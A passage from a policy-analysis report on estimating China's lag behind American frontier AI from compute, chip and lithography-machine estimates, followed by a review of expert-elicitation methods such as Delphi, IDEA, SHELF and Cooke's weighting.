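The lag depends on the logarithm of the rival's compute, so it is fairly insensitive to the number of chips. Doubling the rival's compute shortens the lag by ln 2 / ln 15 years, or about three months. If two experts disagreed only about the rival's compute, their compute estimates would have to differ by a factor of 15 for their lag estimates to differ by a year.

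The formula also implies that if the rival keeps its tenth of the leader's compute, faster progress shortens the lag in months, because the leader passed the rival's level more recently. But the rival may not keep up. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the rival's only threefold, the lag grows by ln(5/3) / ln 15, or a little over two months, every year.

### Why the measured gap is shorter

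With two million H100 equivalents against 30 million, the formula gives a lag of ln 15 / ln 15, or exactly one year. Measured lags are somewhat shorter. Epoch AI's average was seven months, and CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight. CAISI later judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be about level with an American model released some six months earlier, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A lag of eight months corresponds to a sixfold disadvantage in effective compute, because 15^(8/12) is about 6, which leaves a factor of 2.5 in the 15-fold hardware gap unexplained.

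Copying may partly explain why the lag is shorter than the formula predicts. The formula already assumes that Chinese developers have methods as good as the American ones, which is plausible when so much research is public. If their methods were six months old, the predicted lag would be even longer. But a follower also learns which ideas failed without spending compute to test them. Distillation saves more compute, since the follower trains on answers the leader's model has already produced.

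The size of distillation's contribution is disputed. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic accused Moonshot and Zhipu, among others, of distilling its models, while Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

Differences in how the two countries allocate their chips could account for the factor without any copying. Several competing companies share the American chips and use many of them to serve customers around the world. If the best Chinese developer put 12.5% of the national stock into its largest run while the best American one put in 5%, China's fifteenfold disadvantage in chips would become a sixfold disadvantage in the size of the largest run.

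The measurement may also understate China's lag. Outsiders test released models, so the comparison leaves out any stronger model that an American company has not released. The true lag could therefore be a year, as the formula predicts.

One measured lag can't show which of these explanations is right, and they lead to different forecasts. If distillation supplied the whole factor of 2.5, the lag should lengthen to a year once American companies put a stop to it, but if spending supplied the factor, the lag should not change. Multiplying the rival's compute by 2.5 reproduces today's lag but doesn't show which outcome to expect. Saif Khan, Brown's co-author, told ChinaTalk in a separate interview that the reasons for the roughly eight-month American lead are not well understood.

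Splitting training into stages would let the quantitative model represent measures that affect pretraining and post-training differently, which it can't do with one number for effective compute. Pretraining builds an AI model's general abilities and takes most of the compute, while post-training refines how it performs particular tasks. Lin quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects action against distillation to slow intermediate releases fairly soon, because it affects post-training. Limits on remote compute would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

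### How the uncertainty combines

Experts give ranges for most inputs, and the width of the combined range depends on whether the errors in those inputs are related. Suppose the model multiplies three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of two either way, so that its 90% range runs from half the central estimate to double it. If the errors are independent, some will cancel. The squares of the uncertainties add on a logarithmic scale, giving a combined uncertainty of √3 × ln 2 = 1.2, so the product is uncertain by a factor of *e*^1.2, or about 3.3, either way.

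If the errors always go in the same direction, nothing cancels and the combined factor is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. This could happen if one misjudgement causes all three. For example, an expert who overrates Chinese engineering may expect too many chips, too much speed from each chip and too few breakdowns during training.

For the rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, a factor of 3.3 gives a lag of 5 to 15 months, and a factor of 8 gives a lag of 1 to 19 months. Three experts could agree on every input's range and still disagree this much about the lag, because nobody asked them whether the errors were related.

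Errors can also offset each other. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes how many Chinese companies turned to renting computing power overseas after Washington tightened its chip rules in 2023. An analyst who treats chip imports and overseas rentals as unrelated will include cases where both fall sharply or both rise sharply, which makes the range for total computing power too wide.

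Monte Carlo simulation handles such combinations when the formulas are too awkward to work out by hand. A computer draws a random value for each input from the expert's range, calculates the lag, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. Sorting the results gives the range, since 90% of them lie between the 500th and the 9,500th. If the errors in some inputs are related, the computer can draw those inputs together, so that a high value for one tends to come with a high value for another. The result looks very precise, but the 10,000 draws remove only the sampling noise, so the calculated range will be too narrow if the experts' ranges are.

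### Finding the disagreement that matters

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. The table below does this for the invented rival with two million H100 equivalents, facing a leader with 20 million. The starting lag is 10.2 months, and all the ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Low value | High value | Lag at low value | Lag at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
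| Smuggled H100 equivalents | 10,000 | 400,000 | 10.6 months | 9.8 months |
| Rented H100 equivalents | None | 1,500,000 | 13.3 months | 9.2 months |
| Yearly algorithmic gain, both sides | 2 times | 5 times | 12.0 months | 8.6 months |
| Rival's share of stock in largest run | 2.5% | 10% | 13.3 months | 7.1 months |
| Saving from copying the leader | None | 3 times | 10.2 months | 5.3 months |

Debating smuggling would change the panel's forecast by less than a month. The experts would do better to discuss how concentrated the rival's chips are and how much it gains from copying, even though both are harder to research.

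The result holds only for this model, which pools all the chips and assigns 5% of them to the largest training run. That run needs 100,000 H100 equivalents. If one company bought most of the smuggled chips and used them all for training, those chips could supply the entire run, and smuggling would matter a great deal. An expert who objects that the table makes smuggling look trivial may therefore have found a mistake in the model's structure that changing the inputs would not fix.

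Losing all the rented chips lengthens the lag by three months in this example, but that is a national average. Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that without overseas compute, the company's major releases might come more than a year apart rather than six months. Other developers rely less on overseas compute. If the company with the best model loses its chips, the national lag could grow by more than three months.

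### Inputs from published estimates

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for AI 2027, is a worked example of the first steps. Dean expected the number of chips to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year and the performance of each chip by a factor of 1.35. Together, these multiply the world's AI compute by about 2.25 a year, enough to raise it from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. He expected the leading American company to hold 15% to 20% of the total by then.

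AI 2027 gave China about 12% of the world's AI compute, from smuggled chips, older imports and domestic production, and later put about half of it in a single national project. That project would have 6% of the world's compute, around a third of what Dean gave the leading American company. At the growth rates above, a threefold disadvantage means a lag of about five months. The gap between the two countries' total compute would be much larger, so concentrating the chips matters a lot in this scenario.

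About a year and a half later, Dean's growth rate looks about right, but the scenario's figure for China looks high. Growth of 2.25 times a year implies about 36 million H100 equivalents worldwide in October 2026, close to the sum of ChinaTalk's estimates for the two countries. China's two million, including the rented chips, would be about 6% of that total, half the share the scenario assumed. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of compute, a twofold error in China's compute changes the lag by only about three months.

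In the scenario, Chinese spies also steal the leading American model in early 2027. The lag shrinks at once even though China has no more chips, a change that no compute formula would produce. An organiser can model this by giving theft a probability and calculating the lag with and without it, keeping the two results separate because their average would match neither case.

Smuggling estimates are inevitably rough. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The sensitivity table varies smuggling over about the same range, and the lag hardly changes.

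Huawei makes the best-known Chinese AI chips, and estimates of its output have varied almost as much. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn 2026) gives a 2026 target of 750,000 for one new model, the Ascend 950PR. The two figures don't show that output has nearly quadrupled, because the first came from an official defending his controls, the second is a production target, and they may not cover the same chips.

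A model that counted only Huawei's chips would also miss some of China's domestic supply. According to The Korea Times, Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next generation of AI models on its own chips.

### The report on chipmaking machines

In September 2026, the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a new Washington think tank, published a model that starts one step earlier in the supply chain, with the machines that make the chips. Brown and Khan modeled what would happen if the United States and its allies stopped selling China immersion DUV machines, which use deep ultraviolet light to print circuits. The Dutch company ASML makes most of these machines. China already cannot buy ASML's more advanced EUV machines.

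The Singaporean newspaper report *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (Lianhe Zaobao) gives the main inputs. Brown and Khan estimate that Chinese-owned factories imported 343 immersion lithography machines between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 of these are NXT:1980i machines, which can make the circuits for Huawei's AI chips. The factories bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025. Brown and Khan estimate that each one could support production equivalent to more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips a year, if the factory has enough of the other equipment it needs.

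They then calculated an upper limit on China's AI chip production. Brown told ChinaTalk that they assumed China would learn to make the other tools, such as those for etching and for depositing thin layers of material, leaving lithography as the only constraint. They also assumed that China would move every lithography machine to its most advanced factories and make only AI chips. Even then, the machines it already has could produce only about a tenth of American output through 2035. If China kept importing machines at the rate of 2024 and 2025, it might approach or even reach parity in ten years.

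A ceiling on China's AI chip output is useful because it holds under most assumptions about Chinese intentions. If China can't match American output with every machine making AI chips, it can't do so while using some of them to make phone chips.

The lithography ceiling is a poor guide to actual production, though, because output depends on whichever step is scarcest. At 100,000 chips each, the 270 machines could support 27 million chips a year, 36 times Huawei's reported target for the 950PR, which fewer than eight machines could meet. The comparison is rough because the chips aren't identical, but something other than the number of lithography machines must be limiting Chinese output today. It could be other tools, memory, defective chips or competing demand.

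This also explains how other experts can seem to disagree about the same factories. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, consider it almost certain that China's machines can print millions of high-end dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, in 2026. But IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* finds that restrictions on chipmaking tools have significantly limited Chinese production. Both can be true, because the factories' actual output, which IAPS describes, can be lower than what their lithography machines could print.

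The claim about parity depends on more than continued imports. Ninety machines a year for ten years would add 900 to the existing 343, making the fleet about 3.6 times as large. If the present fleet could make a tenth of American output in the mid-2030s, the larger one could make a little over a third. To reach parity, China would also need to get more from each machine, or American growth would have to slow. Brown includes slower American growth in the scenario, but people who repeat only the headline may leave it out.

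According to ChinaTalk's summary of the report, stopping tool exports now could leave China making roughly one hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. That is ten times lower than the ceiling of one tenth. The ceiling is the most China could make if it used every lithography machine for AI chips, while the lower figure is a projection of where a ban could lead.

How much this would affect the lag depends on how fast AI is improving by then. If compute stocks differed by the same ratios and effective compute still grew fifteenfold a year, a ratio of 10 would mean a lag of 10 months, and a ratio of 100 a lag of 20 months. If growth had slowed to threefold a year, the lags would be 2.1 and 4.2 years. Brown and Khan's model covers only chips, so using it to forecast the lag requires a separate assumption about the growth rate.

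Some of the inputs are hard to check. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* finds the total plausible but notes that nobody can reconstruct the yearly purchases from ASML's published accounts. If correct, the yearly figures mean China bought about 70% of the 129 immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 and 68% of the 131 it sold in 2025. ASML's sales to China were unusually high in those years. It is also unclear how many of the machines are running.

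The biggest assumption is that China won't soon make good immersion machines. Brown doesn't expect it to make enough of them until some way into the 2030s, and AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* points to the mid-2030s. But analysts at the bank UBS think high-volume production could come in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). If UBS is right, the limit of 343 machines could stop mattering well before 2035. A panel using the CTS model should spend more time on when China will reach high-volume production than on whether Chinese factories bought 89 or 95 machines.

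### Whether breaking up an estimate helps

The argument for a shared model so far has been that it makes disagreements easier to see. Psychologists have used a simple version of such a model to test whether it also makes estimates more accurate. They ask some people to estimate an unfamiliar quantity directly and others to estimate its components, which the experimenter then multiplies together.

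MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental decomposition: When does it work?*, reanalysed two earlier studies and found that breaking an estimate into parts had improved accuracy on nine problems with very large, uncertain answers, but not on six problems without such answers. They then ran new experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems, and found the same pattern. On the more ordinary quantities, breaking up the estimate often made people less accurate.

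Most people have no feel for a number like 300 million, so a direct guess can easily be wrong by a factor of 100. They may know the components to within a factor of two or three, and some of the errors cancel when the components are multiplied. But when a direct guess is already fairly good, multiplying several rough estimates adds error.

The shared model should help experts estimate the compute in a rival's largest training run, since few people can guess whether it is 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. There is little point in using seven uncertain inputs to derive the rival's current lag, which is a matter of months and which several organisations have measured directly. Organisers would probably do better to start from the measured lag and use the model only to estimate how it will change. For example, if the lag is now eight months and the model estimates that new rules halving the rival's compute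 will add three, the forecast is eleven months, subject to the uncertainty in both figures.

Better central estimates don't guarantee better ranges. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, asked people for whole probability distributions, either directly or through components, and found that using components improved neither accuracy nor calibration. Experts who give too narrow a range for the lag may do the same for the chips.

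### Whether experts should overrule the model

The experts will want to change the lag the model produces. They may know about a new factory, a forthcoming rule or a talented team that its inputs leave out. The best evidence on such changes comes from companies that forecast sales, where software makes a statistical forecast and staff adjust it by hand.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, people's adjustments to the software's forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. This is probably because people make large adjustments when they know something important that the software doesn't, such as a planned promotion, but make many small ones without such knowledge.

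Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues took this as a sign of optimism, and sales forecasters do tend to hope for high sales.

A panel on a rival's AI could sensibly require a written reason for each adjustment and reject any that changes the estimated lag by only a week or two. It could also record adjustments that make the rival look stronger separately from those that make it look weaker, because a panelist's institution may favor one direction. The US Air Force gave high estimates of Soviet missiles when it wanted more of its own, and an agency that administers export controls has a motive to believe that the controls are slowing the rival down.

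The comparison with sales software is loose because that software had a long record of past results to learn from, and staff could soon see whether their changes had helped. A model of a rival's compute has a few uncertain data points and no such record, so experts have less reason to defer to it, and nobody can tell which of their adjustments to trust.

### When everyone uses the wrong model

A shared model can give everyone the same error. If ten experts use one spreadsheet that leaves out distillation, they will all overestimate the rival's lag, and their agreement will look like confirmation. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* calls it a common fallacy to assume that China must follow the American path from DUV to EUV machines, and predicts that China will look for ways around existing bottlenecks. If that is correct, a model based on counts of lithography machines could mislead everyone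 who uses it, however carefully they estimate the inputs.

The cost of shared errors can be calculated. If *n* experts each have a typical error of σ, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*]

Using a common model could make each expert more accurate but their average less accurate, if it made their errors more correlated. Suppose that each of ten experts is typically wrong by six months. Their average is typically wrong by 1.9 months if their errors are independent, 3.2 months if the errors have a correlation of 0.2, and 5.4 months if the correlation is 0.8, which is hardly better than asking one person. If a common model cut each expert's error to five months but raised the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8, the error of the average would rise from 3.2 months to 4.5.

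One remedy is to have each expert estimate the lag, with reasons, before seeing the model or anyone else's answer. Organisers then have judgements that the model hasn't influenced. If most experts say six months and the model gives twelve, the organisers should look for a missing factor before asking the experts to revise.

Another is to use models with different structures. One could work from chips to capability, as above. A second could extend the measured lag and ignore chips, and a third could follow individual companies, including what they rent and whom they copy. Changing the inputs to one spreadsheet is not a substitute, since every version will omit whatever its designer didn't think of. When the models disagree, the official should see each result. If a chip model gives twelve months and a trend gives seven, reporting only the average of nine and a half would leave out why they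 differ. The reason could be copying, spending or unreleased models, and the forecast depends on which of these lasts.

Both remedies reduce the correlation between errors but do not remove it, because an expert who has never opened the organisers' spreadsheet may still have taken the number of Chinese chips from the same source its builder used.

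## How experts are questioned in rounds

In 1951, in the first Delphi exercise, RAND asked seven experts to imagine that they were Soviet planners choosing targets in American industry. The experts had to estimate how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs would cut American arms production to a quarter of its level at the time. Dalkey and Helmer questioned them repeatedly, with feedback in between, to get the most reliable consensus they could, as they described in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963).

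The panel had four economists, a specialist in how well buildings and machinery withstand attack, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. *Making a risky decision without data to guide you* (Mukherjee, 2017) reports that their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. By the fifth questionnaire, about a month later, they ranged from 167 to 360, and the median had risen from 200 to 276.

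No attack took place, so nobody knows whether 276 was a better answer than 200. The experts had all received the same figures on American production and target locations, which could have made their answers converge even if their reasoning was unsound. Mukherjee adds that they could have talked to each other during the week between rounds, compromising their anonymity.

Linstone and Turoff (1975) point out in *The Delphi Method* that a computer model would have required very costly data collection and a program almost too large for the computers of the early 1950s. Even then, guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy would have dominated its results.

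Although the experts were playing Soviet planners, the question suited them because the answer depended mostly on American factories, which Americans could study.

### The Delphi procedure

Delphi exercises vary, but most follow these steps:

1. The organisers send the experts a set of questions, usually with background material.
2. Each expert replies privately with a number and reasons for it.
3. The organisers send everyone the median, the range covering the middle half of the answers, and a summary of the reasons, without names.
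4. The experts keep or revise their answers. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described, organisers invite anyone outside the middle half to defend the answer or reconsider it.
5. After two or more rounds, the organisers report the median of the final answers and how much they still vary.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) presented the procedure as a remedy for three problems with meetings. The person who talks most has a lot of influence, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the discussion serves the members' own interests rather than helping to solve the problem. People give in to the majority, sometimes against the evidence of their own eyes, as the psychologist Solomon Asch had shown. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure from dominant members and from the majority, and the organisers can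 leave out irrelevant remarks when they summarise the answers.

The organisers have a great deal of influence. Linstone and Turoff warn that organisers can write their own preconceptions into the questions or summarise the answers badly. They can also ignore disagreements until the dissenters give up and drop out, which produces an artificial consensus.

Helmer's rule about the middle half may add to this problem. If most of a panel puts China's lag at six to ten months, an expert who says 18 has to defend that figure in writing, but could avoid the work by changing it to ten. That expert may be the only one who knows about a failed factory, so a good organiser will ask people in the middle to justify their answers too.

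RAND also published one of the method's harshest critics, Sackman, who argued in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had shown its principles and methods to be scientifically sound.

### The CIA's estimate of Soviet priorities

Between November 1970 and April 1971, the CIA tried Delphi by asking some of its employees to rate how much priority Moscow would give to improving each part of its strategic forces over the next five to 15 years. The CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971) reports that, on a 100-point scale, the middle half of the answers spanned 39 points on average in the first round, 31 in the second and 29 in the third. The CIA's analysts concluded that two rounds were usually enough. In *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), Dalkey had also found that most of the convergence came between the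 first round and the second.

Nobody could have scored these forecasts, even years later, because no record shows how many points of priority Moscow gave to a weapon. But the exercise did show how much the answers depended on what participants assumed about the arms-control talks then under way. In the third round, they gave separate ratings for three possible outcomes of the talks. Missile defence ranked first among 43 objectives if the talks ended without a deal, but 11th if they produced a limit on missile defences. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such a limit in 1972.

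Even missile defence's fall to 11th place depended on how the analysts combined the ratings, since another method put it fourth using the same answers. They noted that the choice of method seemed to affect the rankings much more than the arms-control assumptions did.

### Letting the experts talk

Written summaries can leave misunderstandings unresolved. For example, one expert may count a model that a Chinese company trained in Malaysia as Chinese while another doesn't, and neither will discover this from the group's median estimate. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") addresses this by having experts make a private estimate, discuss the question, and then make a second private estimate.

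In the investigation stage, the experts study the evidence and privately give a lowest plausible value, then a highest plausible value, then a best guess. Asking for the best guess last discourages them from settling on a number and drawing a narrow range around it. They then see everyone's estimates, often under pseudonyms, and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks people with very different answers to explain their reasoning. Afterwards, each expert makes a second estimate in private, so nobody has to back down in public or agree with the group. The organiser then combines the second estimates, usually by taking their mean.

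IDEA depends on a good facilitator, because conversation lets forceful people dominate again. It also requires everyone to take part at the same time, whereas Delphi panelists can answer when it suits them.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, has experts agree on a single probability distribution. For example, they might be asked how long a Chinese developer will take to match a certain American model. They first review the evidence and practise on other questions. Each expert then privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers, shows everyone the curves and leads a discussion of why they differ.

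The group then must agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing that discussion. This is easier than reaching full agreement, because experts can keep their own opinions while accepting that the observer would give some weight to the others'.

Before finishing, the facilitator tells the group what its curve implies. If the experts choose a median of 12 months and quartiles of 9 and 16, a lognormal curve, a common choice for durations, gives a 5% chance that the Chinese developer will take more than two years. Experts who think a delay that long is much more likely have to change the quartiles or choose another curve. This check makes the experts think about the ends of the range, which people often neglect even when their figures for the middle are sensible.

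SHELF's consensus may still reflect seniority more than evidence, and an official who sees only the agreed curve won't know how far apart the experts were. Organisers can reduce this problem by also publishing each expert's curve.

### Weighting experts by their performance

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The organisers write ten or more seed questions for the test. They know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. A panel on Chinese chips might estimate China's imports of some type of machine for a month whose figures are about to come out. For both the seed questions and the real ones, each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

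Those three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With *p* for these expected proportions, *s* for the actual ones and *N* for the number of seed questions, the organiser calculates

*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

*D* is zero if the proportions match exactly, and grows as they diverge. The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. The organiser calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Unlike with Brier scores, a higher *C* is better.

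The information score *K* rewards narrow ranges. The organiser takes the full span of plausible answers, which runs from a little below the lowest value anyone gave to a little above the highest. If *r*ᵢ is the share of that span that interval *i* covers, the score on one question is

*K* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

and the organiser averages it over the questions. An expert's weight is *C* × *K*, or zero if *C* falls below a cut-off.

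The table compares two invented experts on ten seed questions, each with plausible answers from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three numbers for every question.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile, median, 95th percentile | 20, 50, 80 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score *C* | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
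| Information score *K* | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| *C* × *K* | 0.15 | 0.0032 |
| Share of the weight | 98% | 2% |

The confident expert's information score is almost eight times higher, but only four of the ten answers fell within the expert's ranges, when about nine should have. Calibration scores usually determine the weights because they vary much more than information scores. With a cut-off of 0.05, the confident expert would have no weight.

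Cooke's model keeps experts from gaining influence through reputation or confidence, but it needs good seed questions. Ten questions are few for judging an expert's calibration, and they also have to resemble the real question. When the rival is secretive, organisers can only test experts on what the rival has disclosed or outsiders have measured. Experts who predict import statistics well may know nothing about a secret training run.

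### Combining the answers

Except in SHELF, someone has to combine the experts' forecasts into one. If five experts put the probability of a Chinese model taking the lead within two years at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%, the mean is 27% and the median is 20%.

Another option is the geometric mean of odds. The organiser converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.429 and 2.333. The fifth root of their product is 0.271, which converts back to a probability of 0.271/1.271, or about 21%.

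The methods differ more if the last expert says 99% instead of 70%:

| Method | Last expert says 70% | Last expert says 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 33% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 36% |

The median is the safest choice when someone may have misread the question or exaggerated to influence policy. Dalkey pointed out that for a numerical estimate, such as a date, the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the answers. But the median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, even if the expert who said 99% is the only one who has seen the new model.

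The mean gives that expert some influence. Dalkey noted that its error can't be larger than the average error of the individual answers. The mean also keeps forecasts consistent. If each expert's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, so do the means, but the medians may not. For example, if three experts each assign 60%, 30% and 10% to three outcomes, and every outcome gets each figure once, all three medians are 30% and their total is only 90%.

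The geometric mean of odds is most useful when the experts have good records and distinguish carefully between, say, 1% and 0.1%, a difference that would barely change an ordinary mean. It is risky with less careful experts, because a single answer of 0% makes the result 0% whatever the others think. Organisers who use it usually limit how extreme an answer can be.

Some organisers then extremise the result, which means moving it further from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the odds of 0.271 become 0.141, and the forecast falls from 21% to 12%. Mandel and Barnes's correction to the Canadian intelligence forecasts, which turned 75% into 90%, amounts to using a power of two.

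Forecasts are extremised because each expert may have evidence that the others lack. For example, two analysts might both start at 50%. Each then finds a different, independent clue that is four times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it isn't, so each says 80%. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If both analysts had found the same clue, though, 80% would be correct and extremising would make the forecast worse.

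Extremising therefore makes most sense when the experts have different information and haven't shared it. After an IDEA discussion, it may count the same evidence twice. Choosing the exponent also requires a record of settled questions, and few questions about a rival's AI have been settled.

### A workshop on an American government project

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, used IDEA in a workshop to forecast whether the US government would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, who describe the workshop in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on American AI policy, with experience at organizations such as the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and AI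 companies.

The organisers defined the AI as a system that would let leading research teams make as much progress on algorithms in one week as they would in ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022. They counted a project as the government's only if the government decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. Participants had to assume that somebody in the United States would build such a system by the end of 2035, so they were not forecasting when it would arrive.

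The online workshop lasted three hours. After practising with ranges and going over the definitions, participants privately entered their first forecasts and reasons. They then saw each other's answers under pseudonyms, along with data on 35 past American innovations. After a facilitated discussion, they privately entered their final forecasts.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney had sorted the innovations into five reference classes and worked out how often the government had led the project:

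| Reference class | Share led by the government |
|---|---|
| Very expensive projects | 78% |
| Ambitious scientific technologies | 63% |
| Technologies with both civilian and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies, such as the computer | 40% |
| Past AI systems | 23% |

An interactive tool gave 59%, with a 90% range of 21% to 88%, if participants treated all five classes as equally relevant. A participant who thought only one class was relevant could have justified any of the figures from 23% to 78%.

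The participants' final forecasts averaged 34%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also divided the total among five kinds of project, giving 14% to a government-led group of laboratories, 9% to a single private contractor, 4% each to a government laboratory and a nationalised company, and 3% to a company acting under legal compulsion. For ten of the 11 participants, the five parts added up to within one percentage point of their overall forecast, which suggests they understood the question.

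According to Anderson-Samways and Delaney, the workshop changed few minds. The participants' first forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in their final ones (an R² of 0.9). This figure doesn't measure movement by the group as a whole, because it would have been 100% if everyone had added ten percentage points. Eight of the 11 participants wrote that the reference classes had led them to raise their forecasts, although most changes were small. The participants' 90% ranges stayed about 50 points wide on average.

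The second estimate, made in the final round, also let participants correct answers to questions they had misread. One question was whether the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government built it. Several participants initially missed the "if", so their first answers were invalid. If the organisers had asked only once, they would have averaged answers to two different questions.

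The overall forecast had a 90% range of 11% to 61%. A range around a probability is an odd idea, so the organisers asked participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to say where that person's answer would probably fall. They then averaged the participants' lower and upper limits separately.

Averaging the limits can hide disagreement. If one expert gives a range of 0% to 20% and another gives 80% to 100%, the average range is 40% to 60%, which overlaps neither. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also tried two other statistical methods and averaging the participants' full distributions, which avoids this problem. The results weren't dramatically different.

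Three participants said that a government project would be more likely if China seemed close to matching or overtaking the United States. Their forecasts of what Washington would do therefore depended on how far behind they assumed China was. The workshop didn't ask about that assumption, so two people who gave 34% could have had very different views of China's progress.

### If the subject were Beijing

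An organiser could use the same procedure to forecast whether the Chinese government would build such a system, but would have trouble finding a similar panel. Some of the American policy experts had worked inside the institutions whose behaviour they were forecasting. Few people outside China have worked for its ministries, army or security services, and serving officials couldn't speak freely to a foreign institute. The panel would probably consist of scholars, former diplomats, intelligence analysts and engineers who had left Chinese companies. The engineers might know the most about AI, but their knowledge would soon go out of date.

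Organisers would also need to rewrite the definition of a government project. Beijing can probably order any Chinese AI company to stop developing a model. Some experts would count this power as government control over when development stops, while others would count only an actual order. They could therefore agree completely about China and still give very different probabilities. Organisers would do better to ask about a specific act, such as a ministry taking ownership of a laboratory, though the government could keep even that secret.

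They would also need new reference classes. Experts who started from China's atomic bomb, satellite navigation system and high-speed railways would expect a state project, while those who started from its recent AI models would expect a private one, since companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek built them.

Experts who don't read Chinese rely on other people's translations, and they may all rely on the same few. The word *anquan*, for example, can mean safety or security, so a policy on AI *anquan* may concern accidents, censorship or foreign spies. If a translator picks the wrong sense, everyone who reads the translation may make the same mistake, and a feedback round will not reveal it. At least some of the panel should read the original documents, and organisers should have someone translate any Chinese version of the questions back into English to check that the meaning has not changed.

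Anonymity also matters more, because a scholar who needs a Chinese visa or has family in China may avoid giving a frank reason in a meeting. Delphi offers more protection than IDEA because the experts never have to meet, and the organisers can rewrite any reason whose details would identify who wrote it.

Experts with security clearances may know classified information that they can't share with the others, such as the existence of a secret Chinese data centre. If they give a high probability without a reason, the others can either ignore it or defer to it, and neither is a good way to weigh evidence. The CIA avoided this problem in 1970 by using only its own employees, but people in one agency tend to read the same reports and share the same assumptions.

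Organisers could instead put the same questions to two panels, one with security clearances and one without, and give the official both forecasts. If the cleared panel said 60% and the other said 20%, the official could ask to see the secret evidence and judge whether it justified the difference.

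## Whether revising after feedback improves accuracy

When experts revise their answers after seeing the rest of the panel's, their average usually becomes slightly more accurate and their answers become much more alike. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which students answered the same questions two or more times within a few hours or days, with no outside news in between.

### What the revised answer has to beat

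People who disagree about whether feedback improves a Delphi panel's accuracy are often making different comparisons. They may be comparing the panel's final answer with a single expert's answer, with the average of the panel's first answers, or with the conclusion of an ordinary meeting.

Averaging several experts' answers is usually more accurate than relying on a single expert, even without a second round. At RAND, Dalkey formed groups of different sizes from his subjects' answers and found that the error of the group median kept falling as the groups grew to 29 members, the largest size he used.

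The best way to test whether feedback improves accuracy is to compare the revised answers with the average of the first answers. The organiser already has that average when the first round ends, and has to decide whether another round is worth the experts' time. Comparing Delphi with a meeting instead helps a ministry decide whether to replace its usual committee with questionnaires.

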